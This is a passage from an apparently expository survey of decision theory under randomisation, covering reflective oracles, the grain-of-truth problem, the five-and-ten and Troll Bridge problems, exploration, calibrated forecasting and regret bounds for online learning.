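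The problem remains NP-hard even without absent-mindedness, when some deterministic policy is always best, so randomising is not the only source of the difficulty. In *Simplifying imperfect recall games*, Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) reorder the player's actions until the player forgets only their own earlier actions, which extends a class of such games solvable in polynomial time.

With several players, an equilibrium may not exist. Tewolde and colleagues show that deciding whether one exists, up to a very small error, is complete for a complexity class that is probably harder than NP. This holds even for two-player zero-sum games in which one player has perfect memory.

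Researchers therefore often look for a policy that the agent could not improve by changing what it does on a single occasion. The driver met this condition at p = 2/3. Such a policy is much easier to find than a best policy, because an algorithm can reach it through a series of small improvements. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared methods on 61 problems, some modelled on testing AI agents in simulation. A commercial solver that looks for the best policy failed on all but tiny instances. Regret matching, a method from game theory that favours actions the agent would have gained by taking more often, was usually much faster than standard gradient methods and found policies at least as good.

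Such a policy can still be far from the best, just as one ratifiable policy in Bell and colleagues' coordination game earned only half as much as the best policy.

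## Programs that reason about themselves

A program that can predict its own output can run into the contradiction of the two-box game without an opponent. Suppose a program called Contrary predicts whether it will output 0 or 1, and then outputs the other number, so no definite prediction is correct. Contrary can refer to itself because, by a theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, a program can obtain a copy of its own source code.

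If Contrary tries to predict itself by running a copy of itself, that copy runs another, and so on, so Contrary never outputs anything. The same happens to two programs that play matching pennies by simulating each other. Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano (2015), in *Reflective Oracles*, point out that more computing power would not help. Even a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will eventually stop, cannot in general predict programs that use the oracle themselves.

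### Reflective oracles

Fallenstein and colleagues avoid the contradiction with a different imaginary device, the reflective oracle, which sometimes answers at random. A program can give the oracle the code of any program M and a fraction p between 0 and 1. M may itself toss coins and call the oracle. The oracle answers 1 if M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, and 0 if that probability is less than p. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may give either answer, with any probabilities.

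Contrary can now ask the oracle whether it will output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then output the opposite of the answer. Let x be the probability that the oracle answers 1, so Contrary outputs 1 with probability 1 − x. If x were below 1/2, Contrary would output 1 more than half the time, so the oracle would have to answer 1 every time, making x equal to 1. If x were above 1/2, the oracle would have to answer 0 every time, making x equal to 0. The only consistent value is x = 1/2. Contrary then outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and the oracle may answer at random when the probability equals the threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, the same reasoning gives x = 0.7, and Contrary outputs 1 with probability 0.3.

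A program can narrow down its own probability of outputting 1 to any desired precision by querying the oracle at several thresholds, but it cannot confirm an exact value. This limit is essential because, if the oracle returned exact probabilities, a program could output 0 whenever the returned probability was at least 1/2 and output 1 otherwise, making every answer wrong.

Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a reflective oracle exists by showing that there is a fixed point. For Contrary alone, each guess at x determines which answers would be correct. The correct answer is 1 if the guess is below 1/2 and 0 if it is above 1/2. At exactly 1/2, any probability of answering 1 is allowed. On a graph, the correct answers form a horizontal line at height 1 that drops vertically to height 0 at x = 1/2. The fixed point is where the diagonal, on which the guess equals the answer, crosses the vertical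 part. If the oracle always had to give a definite answer, the vertical part would be missing and the diagonal would pass through the gap.

The general proof treats all programs at once. A candidate assigns a probability to each of the oracle's possible answers and to each program's output. One can correct a candidate by looking one step ahead in every program. If the next step is ordinary computation, the program's corrected probability of outputting 1 is the one listed for its new state. If the next step is a coin toss or an oracle call, the corrected probability is the weighted average of those listed for the two possible new states. The threshold rule corrects the oracle's answers. The candidates form a compact set, and the allowed corrections of any candidate form a convex set, because every probability is allowed at a threshold. An infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's theorem,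 which Bell and colleagues used for ratifiable policies, then guarantees that some candidate is one of its own corrections.

The oracle makes a new, independent draw each time a program calls it, even if the query is the same. If it instead tossed a coin once for each query and returned the same result to every caller, Contrary would still output 1 half the time, but another program could make the same query and predict Contrary's output exactly. That program would be a draw-reading predictor. If two players of matching pennies could do this to each other, one would always match and the other would always mismatch, which is impossible. With fresh draws, making Contrary's query gives information only about its probabilities. Contrary cannot predict its own draw either, because the result of an earlier call is independent of the one it will act on.

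### From best responses to Nash equilibria

A reflective oracle lets an agent find its best action with a single question. Suppose the agent can take action 0 or action 1, and that u(0) and u(1) are their expected utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. Fallenstein and colleagues define a program E that outputs 1 with probability

(u(1) − u(0) + 1)/2.

E outputs 1 with probability above 1/2 if action 1 is better and below 1/2 if action 0 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2, then takes action 1 if the oracle answers 1 and action 0 if it answers 0. If action 0 pays $20 (utility 1) and action 1 pays $15 (utility 0.75), E outputs 1 with probability 0.375, so the oracle answers 0 and the agent takes the $20.

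E can also model a world that contains other agents of the same kind. No agent gets stuck in a loop, because each makes its decision with one call to the oracle. In matching pennies, Ann wins if the coins match and Bob wins if they differ. Let a and b be the probabilities that Ann and Bob play heads, and let a win be worth 1 and a loss 0. Heads is worth b to Ann and tails is worth 1 − b, so her E outputs 1 with probability b. Heads is worth 1 − a to Bob and tails is worth a, so his E outputs 1 with probability 1 − a. Ann therefore plays heads for certain if b is above 1/2 and tails for certain if it is below, while Bob plays heads for certain if a is below 1/2 and tails for certain if it is above. The only consistent values are a = b = 1/2.

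Fallenstein and colleagues prove that such agents play a Nash equilibrium if and only if the oracle is reflective for the questions they ask. CDT does not specify how an indifferent agent should break a tie. Here the oracle breaks it, and in matching pennies the only consistent way to do so is a fair draw.

These agents still follow CDT, since each compares its actions while holding everyone else's probabilities fixed. Their policies are therefore ratifiable, but may not have the highest advance value. In Death in Damascus with unequal cities, suppose Death runs the man's program with fresh oracle calls. The oracle would send him to Aleppo two thirds of the time, although his best policy is to flip a fair coin.

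Many different oracles satisfy the definition. Suppose a program asks the oracle whether the program itself will output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs the oracle's answer. The oracle can consistently answer 1 always, never or half the time. Fallenstein and colleagues show that every Nash equilibrium of a game corresponds to some reflective oracle. Two drivers who meet on a narrow road might both keep left under one oracle and both keep right under another. They will crash if one relies on the first oracle and the other on the second, so they must share an oracle.

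### The grain-of-truth problem

The players discussed so far know one another's programs. In 1993 the economists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who have to learn how the others behave in an infinitely repeated game. They assumed that each player's initial beliefs give positive probability to what the others will actually do, a condition called a "grain of truth", and that each player plays a best response to those beliefs. They proved that play then eventually comes close to an approximate Nash equilibrium.

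Finding a large class of policies for which this condition holds is hard. An agent that can work out a best response to every policy in a class usually has to be more powerful than any policy in it. The agent's own policy is then outside the class, so opponents who consider only policies in the class have ruled it out.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein (2016), in *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem*, illustrate this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. They consider the class of policies that cooperate until a particular round, or for ever, but defect permanently once the opponent has defected. The best response to any beliefs about these policies is also in the class. If they add tit-for-tat, which copies the opponent's last move, the best response is no longer in the class.

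The solution is the class of everything that programs can produce using coin tosses and one shared reflective oracle. This class includes all computable policies. For agents to include one another in their hypotheses, it must also contain an agent's average prediction over all its hypotheses and a best response to that prediction.

Programs that never halt are a problem for the average prediction because they leave some probability unassigned. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.5, and otherwise runs for ever. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) uses a definition in which the oracle answers as if the probability of a 1 were some fixed number between 0.3 and 0.5. Leike and colleagues' definition was looser and let the oracle answer at random for any threshold in that range. Under both definitions, the oracle handles the unassigned probability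 consistently for every program that queries it.

A program may be unable to find a best response when two actions have exactly equal value. It can calculate the values to more and more decimal places, but it will never find a difference and may never be able to stop. The oracle compares them in one call and may answer at random if they tie. Leike and colleagues note that some deterministic policy is always optimal, as the Bayesian argument implies, but that a program with the oracle typically cannot compute it. The agent randomises because it cannot detect ties, and it loses nothing by doing so.

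Earlier theorems had suggested that no such class could exist. Dean Foster and Peyton Young showed that players fail to learn to predict each other if small random amounts from a continuous distribution are added to their payoffs. In matching pennies, heads and tails would then almost never have exactly the same value, so rational players would not randomise, and a player who could predict its opponent would exploit it. Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) reply in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* that the payoffs in their setting must be computable, which excludes most such changes. The oracle can also adjust what it attributes to programs that never halt until the two values are exactly equal. This answers the theorem, but it makes the players' randomness depend on exact ties that the oracle arranges.

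Wyeth and colleagues also found that the 2016 paper had not correctly stated and proved the result for Kalai and Lehrer's players, and they supplied a proof. In a known repeated game, Bayesian players with suitable beliefs over the class eventually play almost as they would in an approximate Nash equilibrium. If they play matching pennies and care little about future rounds, each eventually chooses heads or tails with nearly equal probability.

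If the players don't know what game they are in, a grain of truth is not enough. In an example by Leike and colleagues, one player of matching pennies keeps repeating heads, heads, tails and the other always plays heads. The first wins two thirds of the rounds and could win them all by always playing heads. But each player starts out strongly believing that departing from its routine will end all rewards for ever, so neither experiments.

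Thompson sampling solves this problem by adding randomness of another kind. The agent draws a hypothesis at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for that hypothesis for a while, and then draws again. Leike and colleagues prove that if all the agents do this, the probability that each is playing a nearly best response approaches 1, even in an unknown game.

### What a computer can do without the oracle

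No program can compute the probabilities with which a reflective oracle answers. If one could, a version of Contrary could estimate, without calling the oracle, the probability that the oracle answers 1 to the question about that version. It would output 0 if the estimate was above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Since this program uses no randomness, the oracle would have to predict its output with certainty, but the program would output the opposite of the prediction.

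Leike and colleagues prove that at least one reflective oracle is limit-computable, meaning a program can produce guesses that converge to the right probabilities, although nobody can tell how close the current guess is. Their algorithm starts with an approximate answer to one question and adds one question at a time. When it has answers to k questions, it runs the programs they concern for k steps to check for contradictions. If it cannot extend its answers without a contradiction, it goes back and changes earlier ones. At any given level of precision, it revises each answer only finitely many times. Wyeth and colleagues extend the result to programs with more than two possible outputs. Some other reflective oracles are not limit-computable.

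They find it hard to justify the assumption that all players use the same oracle. They think it is more reasonable for a single agent that predicts itself, and speculate that it might suit members of a common culture.

Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, apply reflective oracles to agents that predict their own actions along with everything else. Such an agent treats its choice as evidence of what similar agents will do, as in EDT, so two copies can cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma even though the only Nash equilibrium is for both to defect. Meulemans and colleagues prove that if these agents have a grain of truth, they converge to policies that are approximately best responses to their own beliefs, including beliefs about how their actions correlate with those of others. Reflective oracles are therefore compatible with both CDT and EDT,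 and do not determine which an agent should follow.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that can predict its own actions may become certain of them, and then have trouble judging the alternatives. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate this with an agent that can take either a $5 note or a $10 note and wants as much money as possible. Suppose it is sure that it will take the $5. To calculate the expected utility of taking the $10 by conditioning, it needs probabilities of the form

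P(outcome | takes $10) = P(outcome and takes $10) / P(takes $10) = 0/0,

which is undefined. Probability theory does not stop it from assuming that taking the $10 would leave it with nothing. It then takes the $5 and never finds out that it was wrong.

An agent that relies on proofs can reach the same conclusion by valid logic. Suppose it searches for a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, takes the $5 if it finds one, and otherwise takes the $10. The argument uses Löb's theorem: if a logical system can prove that a statement would be true if it were provable, the system can prove the statement.

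1. Let S be the statement "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0."
2. If S is provable, an agent that searches for long enough finds the proof and takes the $5.
3. The first half of S is then true. The second half is true as well, because in logic an "if" statement with a false condition counts as true.
4. So S is true if it is provable. The agent's logic can prove this, and by Löb's theorem it can therefore prove S.

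The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

Making the agent slightly unsure of its action does not help much. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that almost always takes the left path and would go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits. Conditioning on the agent taking the right path then gives a definite answer, but that answer describes what would happen to a malfunctioning agent. If the agent goes left because of this answer, it has learned nothing about the path on the right.

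### Exploring at random

The agent can avoid the problem by sometimes deliberately choosing the note it thinks is worse. Suppose it does this 1% of the time. If it believes S, it expects to earn $4.95 on average but actually earns $5.05, so believing S no longer makes S true. A reader called Gurkenglas proposed a version of this with an infinitely small probability in the comments on *Decision Theory* (abramdemski and Garrabrant, 2018). Garrabrant replied that this was a grain of exploration, not just of uncertainty, because the agent does sometimes take the $10.

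Demski and Garrabrant call this method epsilon-exploration, and Bell and colleagues' ε-greedy learners explored the same way. In 1,000 rounds, the agent takes the $10 about ten times and gets $10 each time. Once it has learned to prefer the $10, exploring costs it an average of 5 cents a round.

The draw now has to be hidden from the agent itself while it evaluates its options. If the agent knew it was not about to explore, it would again be certain of its action. It could also treat exploratory rounds as a separate case and ignore what it had learned in them. Demski and Garrabrant suggest keeping the agent from predicting its exploration by making it take a different action whenever it is too sure of what it will do.

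By exploring, an agent learns what happens when it takes an action unexpectedly. In the comments, Garrabrant argues that an agent with private random bits that affect only its action can use them to measure what the action causes. An agent needs this information to follow CDT, but it can mislead the agent if the environment responds to its policy.

Demski and Garrabrant's example is an agent that applies for a job as a security guard. The interviewer is an excellent judge of character, or can read the agent's source code, and wants somebody who won't steal. Suppose the job is worth 10, stealing adds 5, and the interviewer hires anyone whose probability of stealing is below 5%. An agent that steals only 1% of the time, to explore, gets the job and learns that stealing raises its payoff from 10 to 15. If it makes stealing its normal policy, it won't get the job and earns nothing. Bell and colleagues'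 learners took both boxes in Newcomb's problem for the same reason.

### Troll Bridge

In Abram Demski's blog post *Troll Bridge*, the environment responds to the exploratory draw itself, rather than to the agent's probabilities as in the security guard's case. An agent can cross a bridge for a payoff of 10 or stay on its own side for 0. If it crosses for what Demski calls a "dumb reason", which includes a random exploration step, a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

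A simple reinforcement learner's success against this troll depends on its initial estimate of the value of crossing. If the estimate is low, the learner crosses only when it explores, gets −10 each time and never raises the estimate. If the estimate is high, it crosses deliberately and keeps getting 10.

An agent that respects logical proofs does worse, whatever it believes at the start. Demski credits the argument to Sam Eisenstat. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10. It can also prove that staying is worth 0, so it will cross only if it is exploring or if its logic is inconsistent. The troll blows up the bridge in both cases. So if the agent can prove that crossing leads to −10, crossing does lead to −10. The agent can prove this conditional itself, so by Löb's theorem it can prove that crossing leads to −10 without that assumption. It therefore never crosses deliberately,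 although the bridge would hold if it did.

The agent would refuse to cross even if it lost only a millionth of a unit in the explosion, so it is not weighing a risk. According to Demski, an agent that discovers proofs gradually might cross safely for a long time, gaining 10 each time, and then find this proof and stop.

The argument requires that the troll can recognise exploration. If the troll could not tell an exploratory crossing from a deliberate one, it would have to leave the bridge standing for both or destroy it for both. If it left the bridge standing, an exploring agent would get 10, and the step from "provable" to "true" would fail.

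The problem also arises without a coin. An agent can avoid the false proof in the five-and-ten problem by following the "chicken rule", which tells it to take any action it has proved it will not take. As long as its logic is consistent, it can then never prove that it will avoid an action. But a troll that blows up the bridge whenever this rule makes the agent cross leads to the same circular proof. Demski calls this a catch-22, because an agent without the rule is open to the false proofs that the rule was meant to prevent.

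The blog post *Musings on Exploration* objects that Troll Bridge is unfair, because randomised experiments are a basic way of learning about causes and one can design a troll to punish almost any method of exploring. This is a good defence of simple learners, which can do nothing about an environment that punishes their experiments. It is a weaker defence of the logical agent, which could cross safely and is prevented only by its own reasoning. Demski draws a similar distinction in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021), where he says the real problem is an agent that refuses to cross no matter what it initially believes.

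Demski proposes that an agent's estimate of what an action would lead to should match its conditional expectation in real situations, but need not match it inside a hypothetical argument. While supposing it has proved that crossing is bad, the agent could still value crossing at 10 and cross. The supposed proof would then no longer imply that the agent crosses only when exploring, so the circular argument would fail. He had not yet constructed a theory that works this way.

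### Irreversible actions

Random exploration is also dangerous if some actions cannot be undone. *Musings on Exploration* gives the examples of launching a nuclear arsenal, flying downward when close to the ground, and overwriting one's own source code with random bits. If an agent tries a fatal action with probability 0.001 in each round, it has about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 rounds and less than a 0.01% chance of surviving 10,000. An agent that explores forever at a fixed rate is certain to take the fatal action eventually.

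Garrabrant suggests that an agent could explore very rarely and learn mainly by simulating worlds in which its random bits came out differently. This works only if the environment does not also learn from those worlds. Otherwise, the environment could reward or punish the agent in one world for what it did in another, and the simulations would no longer show the effects of the action alone.

Another option, which both *Musings on Exploration* and Demski's later post prefer to forced exploration, is to explore only when the information seems worth the risk. An agent that thinks an action might destroy the world then has no reason to try it. However, its caution is appropriate only if its beliefs are accurate, and the matching-pennies players who expected to lose all future rewards would still never experiment. *Musings on Exploration* therefore suggests that an agent should at first let a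 human choose whenever it suspects an action may be irreversible.

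## Forecasting and learning against an adversary

When an agent acts repeatedly, an opponent who observes each action learns the random draw behind it, so only the draws for the current and future rounds are still hidden. How much these protect the agent depends on what the opponent can do with the earlier draws.

### Three kinds of adversary

Computer scientists study this question for online algorithms, which have to answer each request before they see the next. In paging, for example, a computer keeps K pages of data in its fast memory. Whenever a program requests a page that is not there, the computer has to fetch it and remove another page to make room. An algorithm for choosing which page to remove has a competitive ratio of c if its number of fetches is never more than c times the number that the adversary who made the requests would need to serve them, plus a constant.

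Ben-David, Borodin and colleagues (1994), in *On the Power of Randomization in Online Algorithms*, distinguish three adversaries, all of whom know the algorithm.

| Adversary | When it chooses its requests | How it serves them itself |
|---|---|---|
| Oblivious | all before the start | in the cheapest way, knowing the whole sequence |
| Adaptive online | one at a time, after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers | immediately, before the algorithm answers |
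| Adaptive offline | one at a time, after seeing the algorithm's earlier answers | at the end, in the cheapest way |

If the memory has room for 100 pages, no deterministic algorithm has a ratio below 100, because an adversary can keep requesting whichever page the algorithm has just removed. An oblivious adversary cannot tell which page a randomised algorithm will remove, so the best randomised algorithm has a ratio of only 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100, or about 5.2, against it.

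Randomising gives no such advantage against an adaptive offline adversary. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if a randomised algorithm achieves some ratio against every such adversary, a deterministic algorithm achieves it too. They treat the problem as a game in which both sides see every move and the adversary wins if the algorithm's cost ever exceeds the limit set by the ratio. One side must have a deterministic winning strategy. If the adversary had one, it would beat every deterministic algorithm, and therefore every randomised one, since a randomised algorithm is a random choice among deterministic ones. So if any randomised algorithm stays within the limit, there must be a deterministic algorithm that does too.

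Randomising does not help here because the adversary responds after the draw. The algorithm sees each request before it answers, but how good its answer turns out to be depends on later requests, which the adversary chooses after seeing that answer. An adaptive online adversary chooses requests in the same way, but it has to commit to its own answer before the algorithm's draw, so randomising can still help against it. The help is limited, because if one randomised algorithm has a ratio of c against adaptive online adversaries and another has a ratio of d against oblivious ones, then some deterministic algorithm has a ratio of at most c × d.

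These theorems show only that a deterministic algorithm exists. Ben-David and colleagues cite a game in which a randomised program achieves a ratio of 1, while no deterministic program achieves any finite ratio.

### Calibrated forecasts

When the agent and the environment move at the same time, the current draw matters more. A forecaster who announces a probability of rain every day is calibrated if, in the long run, it rains on 30% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and likewise for every other forecast. In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982), Philip Dawid proved that forecasters who obey the laws of probability must be certain that their forecasts will be calibrated.

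This certainty is sometimes misplaced. In *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985), Oakes constructed weather that defeats any such forecaster. Nature computes the forecast x, then makes it rain with probability x + 1/2 if x is at most 1/2, and with probability 1 − x if x is higher. Dawid gave a simpler rule the same year, in which it rains if and only if the forecast is below 1/2.

| Forecast | Frequency of rain, Oakes's rule | Frequency of rain, Dawid's rule |
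|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 100% |
| 30% | 80% | 100% |
| 50% | 100% | 0% |
| 51% | 49% | 0% |
| 90% | 10% | 0% |

Under either rule, the frequency of rain never equals the forecast. A forecaster who always says 51% is off by only two percentage points under Oakes's rule, whereas every forecast is off by at least 50 points under Dawid's. Both rules use diagonalisation, which works because nature can calculate a deterministic forecast in advance.

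*Asymptotic Calibration* (Foster and Vohra, 1998) proved that a forecaster who can randomise can be calibrated in the long run whatever nature does. Each day's weather may depend on the forecaster's method and all past forecasts, but not on that day's random draw. The result took seven years to be published. According to *Calibrated Forecasts* (Hart, 2022), many journals rejected it because they thought it could not be true.

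Hart had found a short proof in 1995, based on the minimax theorem.

1. Suppose the forecaster knows nature's strategy, and therefore the probability of rain each day given everything that has happened so far. The forecaster announces this probability, rounded to the nearest 10%.
2. A forecast of 70% then means that the probability is between 65% and 75%. Over enough such days, chance moves the frequency of rain by at most about 5 points, so it is between 60% and 80%.
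3. For every strategy of nature, the forecaster therefore has a reply with an average error of at most 10 points.
4. With a fixed number of days and eleven possible forecasts, this is a finite game. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster has a single randomised strategy that keeps the expected error this low against every strategy of nature.

The last step is surprising because it removes the need to know nature's strategy. Hart also shows that N³ days are enough for an expected error of 1/N, so 1,000 days are enough for an expected error of 10 percentage points and a million for 1 point. The forecaster remembers everything, so by Kuhn's theorem randomising each day works as well as choosing a whole plan at random at the start.

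Hart's proof does not construct the strategy, but other authors have done so. One method, a version of a procedure Dean Foster published in 1999, randomises only between two neighbouring forecasts. Suppose there have been 6 more rainy days than predicted among the days with a 40% forecast, and 3 fewer among the days with a 50% forecast. The forecaster now says 40% with probability 1/3 and 50% with probability 2/3, so that the two past errors cancel when weighted by these probabilities.

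Rain would increase the error for the 40% forecast and reduce the error for the 50% forecast, and a dry day would do the opposite. The squares of the two errors add up to 45. This sum rises by an average of 0.69 if it rains and 0.62 if it stays dry, so nature gains little by choosing one over the other. If nature could see the draw, it would send rain after a forecast of 40% and none after 50%, and the sum would rise by an average of 4.7. The forecaster can always find a suitable pair of neighbouring forecasts, unless some forecast has no error and is safe to use, because it cannot rain less often than a forecast of 0% predicts or more often than a forecast of 100% predicts.

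A forecaster can follow this method without knowing any meteorology, so calibration is poor evidence of expertise. *Optimal Lower Bounds for Online Multicalibration* (2026) describes calibration as a weak guarantee on its own, because it averages over the whole sequence. If it rains every other day, a forecaster who always says 50% is calibrated, even though yesterday's weather is enough to predict today's.

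### Forecasts that leak

If nature sets the weather after observing today's forecast, it has access to the result of the forecaster's random draw, so Dawid's rule defeats randomised forecasters too. Foster and Hart (2018) showed in *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* that a forecaster can still meet a slightly weaker standard.

Ordinary calibration treats forecasts of 29.99% and 30.01% as separate. Suppose it rains on 80 of the 100 days with the first forecast and on 10 of the 200 days with the second. The forecaster is then badly miscalibrated, even though it rained on exactly 30% of the 300 days. Smooth calibration averages the errors of nearby forecasts, giving less weight to those further away, so here the errors cancel.

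Foster and Hart prove that a deterministic forecaster can guarantee an arbitrarily small smooth calibration error. Leaking the forecast then makes no difference, because nature could have calculated it anyway. Against Dawid's rule, for example, the forecaster can say 50.01% on odd days and 49.99% on even days. It then rains every other day, and all the forecasts are close to 50%. The general procedure uses a finite list of forecasts and data from only a fixed number of recent days.

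The forecaster gives up accuracy about small differences, which matters to anyone who acts on a threshold. A person who takes an umbrella only when the forecast is above 50% would carry it on every dry day and leave it behind on every wet one. Someone whose precautions increase gradually with the forecast would take nearly the same precautions every day, which is reasonable if it rains half the time.

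Smooth calibration also restricts what a forecaster can say when people respond to the forecast. If their response is continuous, most forecasts must be close to ones that come true once people have heard them. Suppose that when the forecast says a fraction c of drivers will use a bridge, a fraction 0.9 − 0.6c use it. Most forecasts must then be near 56%, where the two fractions are equal. Foster and Hart point out that finding such fixed points for every continuous response generally requires a more complex procedure than achieving ordinary calibration with a hidden draw.

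### How fast the error can shrink

Researchers usually measure the total error over T days, which is the average error multiplied by T. Hart's N³ days correspond to a total error of order T^(2/3), and nobody proved a better guarantee for more than two decades. Dagan and colleagues improved the guarantee by an unspecified amount in *Breaking the T^(2/3) Barrier for Sequential Calibration* (2024). They also described an oblivious adversary that forces every forecaster, randomised or not, to make a total error of at least order T^0.54389.

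*Efficient Sequential Calibration with O(T^(2/3−ε)) Error Bound* (Zhang, 2026) gave the first polynomial-time forecaster that beats T^(2/3). *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) proved the first bound below T^(2/3) with an explicit exponent, about 0.66294. Ignoring constant factors, this lowers the upper bound on total calibration error over a million days from 10,000 to about 9,500. The lower bound is about 1,800, so the best possible rate is still unknown.

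The best possible rate for online smooth calibration is √T. The survey *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) listed a gap between a lower bound of T^(1/3) and an upper bound of √T. Ji and Gu (2026) closed this gap in *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* by proving a lower bound of √T.

| | Lower and upper bounds in 2025 | Lower and upper bounds in late 2026 |
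|---|---|---|
| Ordinary calibration | T^0.54389 and slightly below T^(2/3) | T^0.54389 and T^0.66294 |
| Smooth calibration | T^(1/3) and √T | √T and √T |

Fair coin tosses would not force an error of √T, because a forecaster can compensate for past errors by shifting the forecast slightly. Ji and Gu therefore use a nature that makes rain a little more likely whenever it has rained more than predicted. If the forecaster compensates, the high forecasts are too high and the low forecasts too low, a pattern that the smooth score detects. If the forecaster doesn't compensate enough, the accumulated error eventually passes √T/3. Nature then repeats the same weather until the end, so the error never shrinks.

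This lower bound also applies to randomised forecasters, even if nature fixes all the weather in advance. A deterministic forecaster published in 2025 achieves an error of order √T, so hidden randomness can improve the error in smooth calibration by at most a constant factor. In ordinary calibration, a deterministic forecaster's error may grow linearly in T.

### Regret

Deterministic and randomised methods differ in the same way when the agent chooses actions. Suppose that in each of T rounds an agent takes one of k actions, each with a loss between 0 and 1. The agent's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best single action.

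Thomas Cover pointed out in the 1960s that every deterministic learner can have regret proportional to T over T rounds. With two actions, the environment works out in each round which one the learner will take, and gives that action a loss of 1 and the other a loss of 0. The learner's total loss is T. The total losses of the two actions also add up to T, so one of them has a total loss of at most T/2, and the learner's regret is at least T/2.

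A learner whose internal randomness is hidden from the adversary can do much better. The EXP3 algorithm gives each action a weight and chooses actions with probabilities roughly proportional to these weights. After each round, it lowers the weight of the action it took, by more if the loss was larger. Because it observes only that action's loss, it first divides the loss by the probability with which it took the action. If that probability is one in ten, the loss counts ten times as much, which on average makes up for the rounds in which the action's loss was not observed.

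The environment may know all the weights, but it must set the losses before the learner draws an action. It can raise the learner's expected loss only by penalising actions with large weights, and those weights then fall. Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012) bound the regret of EXP3 by √(7Tk log k) in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*. With two actions and 10,000 rounds, the bound is about 310, whereas a deterministic learner facing Cover's environment has a regret of at least 5,000. After a million rounds, the bound is about 3,100, or 0.003 per round.

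### Policy regret

Small regret means much less if the environment responds to the agent's past actions. Write f_t(x₁, …, x_t) for the loss in round t when the agent has taken the actions x₁ to x_t, and let X₁, X₂, … be the actions that the agent really takes. Ordinary regret is

E[Σ_t f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min_y E[Σ_t f_t(X₁, …, X_{t−1}, y)].

The second term is the loss from taking action y in every round while the environment goes on responding to the actions the agent actually took. Arora and colleagues object that no agent could ever be in this situation. They propose to compare the agent with one that really does take y in every round and faces the environment's response to that. This is policy regret:

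E[Σ_t f_t(X₁, …, X_t)] − min_y Σ_t f_t(y, …, y).

The two are the same if the environment is oblivious. Otherwise, an agent can have low ordinary regret while causing its own losses. If some action makes the environment penalise every option in the next round, an agent that keeps taking that action has almost no ordinary regret, because no other option would have done better in those rounds.

EXP3 can fail in a similar way. Arora and colleagues describe an environment that runs EXP3's calculations and sets the loss of each action equal to the probability that EXP3 would choose it. With two actions, the probabilities settle at one half, and the learner loses 1/2 per round. Its ordinary regret is small because the other action would also have lost 1/2. But an agent that always took the same action would lose very little. The environment would calculate that EXP3, after such losses, would soon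 switch to the other action, so it would set a low loss for the repeated one.

No learner can keep its policy regret small in every environment. Let y be an action that the learner takes in the first round with some positive probability p. The environment gives a loss of 1 in every later round if the first action was y, and a loss of 0 otherwise. Over T rounds, the learner's expected loss is p(T − 1), while an agent that always takes a different action loses nothing. Ordinary regret is zero here, because the learner's actions after the first round don't affect its loss. Hiding later random draws doesn't help, since the losses depend only on the first action.

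A learner can do better if the environment remembers only the last m actions. It can divide the rounds into blocks and repeat one action throughout each block. After the first m rounds of a block, the environment remembers only that action, so the remaining losses are those of an agent that always takes it. Arora and colleagues prove that this turns an algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T into one with policy regret of order T^(2/3). Over a million rounds, the blocks should be about 100 rounds long, ignoring constant factors.

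Even policy regret, in this form, compares the agent only with fixed actions. In Death in Damascus, a man who always goes to the same city is always caught, so an agent can be caught every time and still have no policy regret. To learn how much a hidden coin helps, an agent has to include randomised policies in the comparison.

### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, reject regret as the standard and do not require the agent to be able to randomise. They illustrate the problem with a simplified version of the adversarial offer. In each round, a program chooses between a safe option that pays 1/2 and a risky option that pays 1 if the program chooses the safe option in that round and 0 otherwise.

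A deterministic program that could foresee its own choice would run into the same contradiction as the self-predicting program Contrary, because it would always prefer the other option. Its regret is 1/2 per round whichever option it takes. If it takes the safe option, it gets 1/2 when the risky one would have yielded 1, and if it takes the risky option, it gets nothing when the safe one would have yielded 1/2.

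A program with a hidden coin can have zero regret by choosing each option half the time if the environment tests it with separate random bits, because both options are then worth 1/2 on average. However, this earns no more than always choosing the safe option. If the program chooses the safe option with probability q, its average earnings are q/2 + (1 − q)q, which peak at 0.5625 when q = 3/4. A program with zero regret therefore earns less than the best randomised policy.

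Oesterheld and colleagues instead consider an agent that makes a choice in each round and also estimates what the choice will earn. It has a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an action and promises a reward. The agent is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates are not higher on average than its rewards.
- If a hypothesis keeps promising more than the agent's own estimate, the agent tests it again and again by doing what it recommends, and finds that its rewards fall further and further short of its promises.

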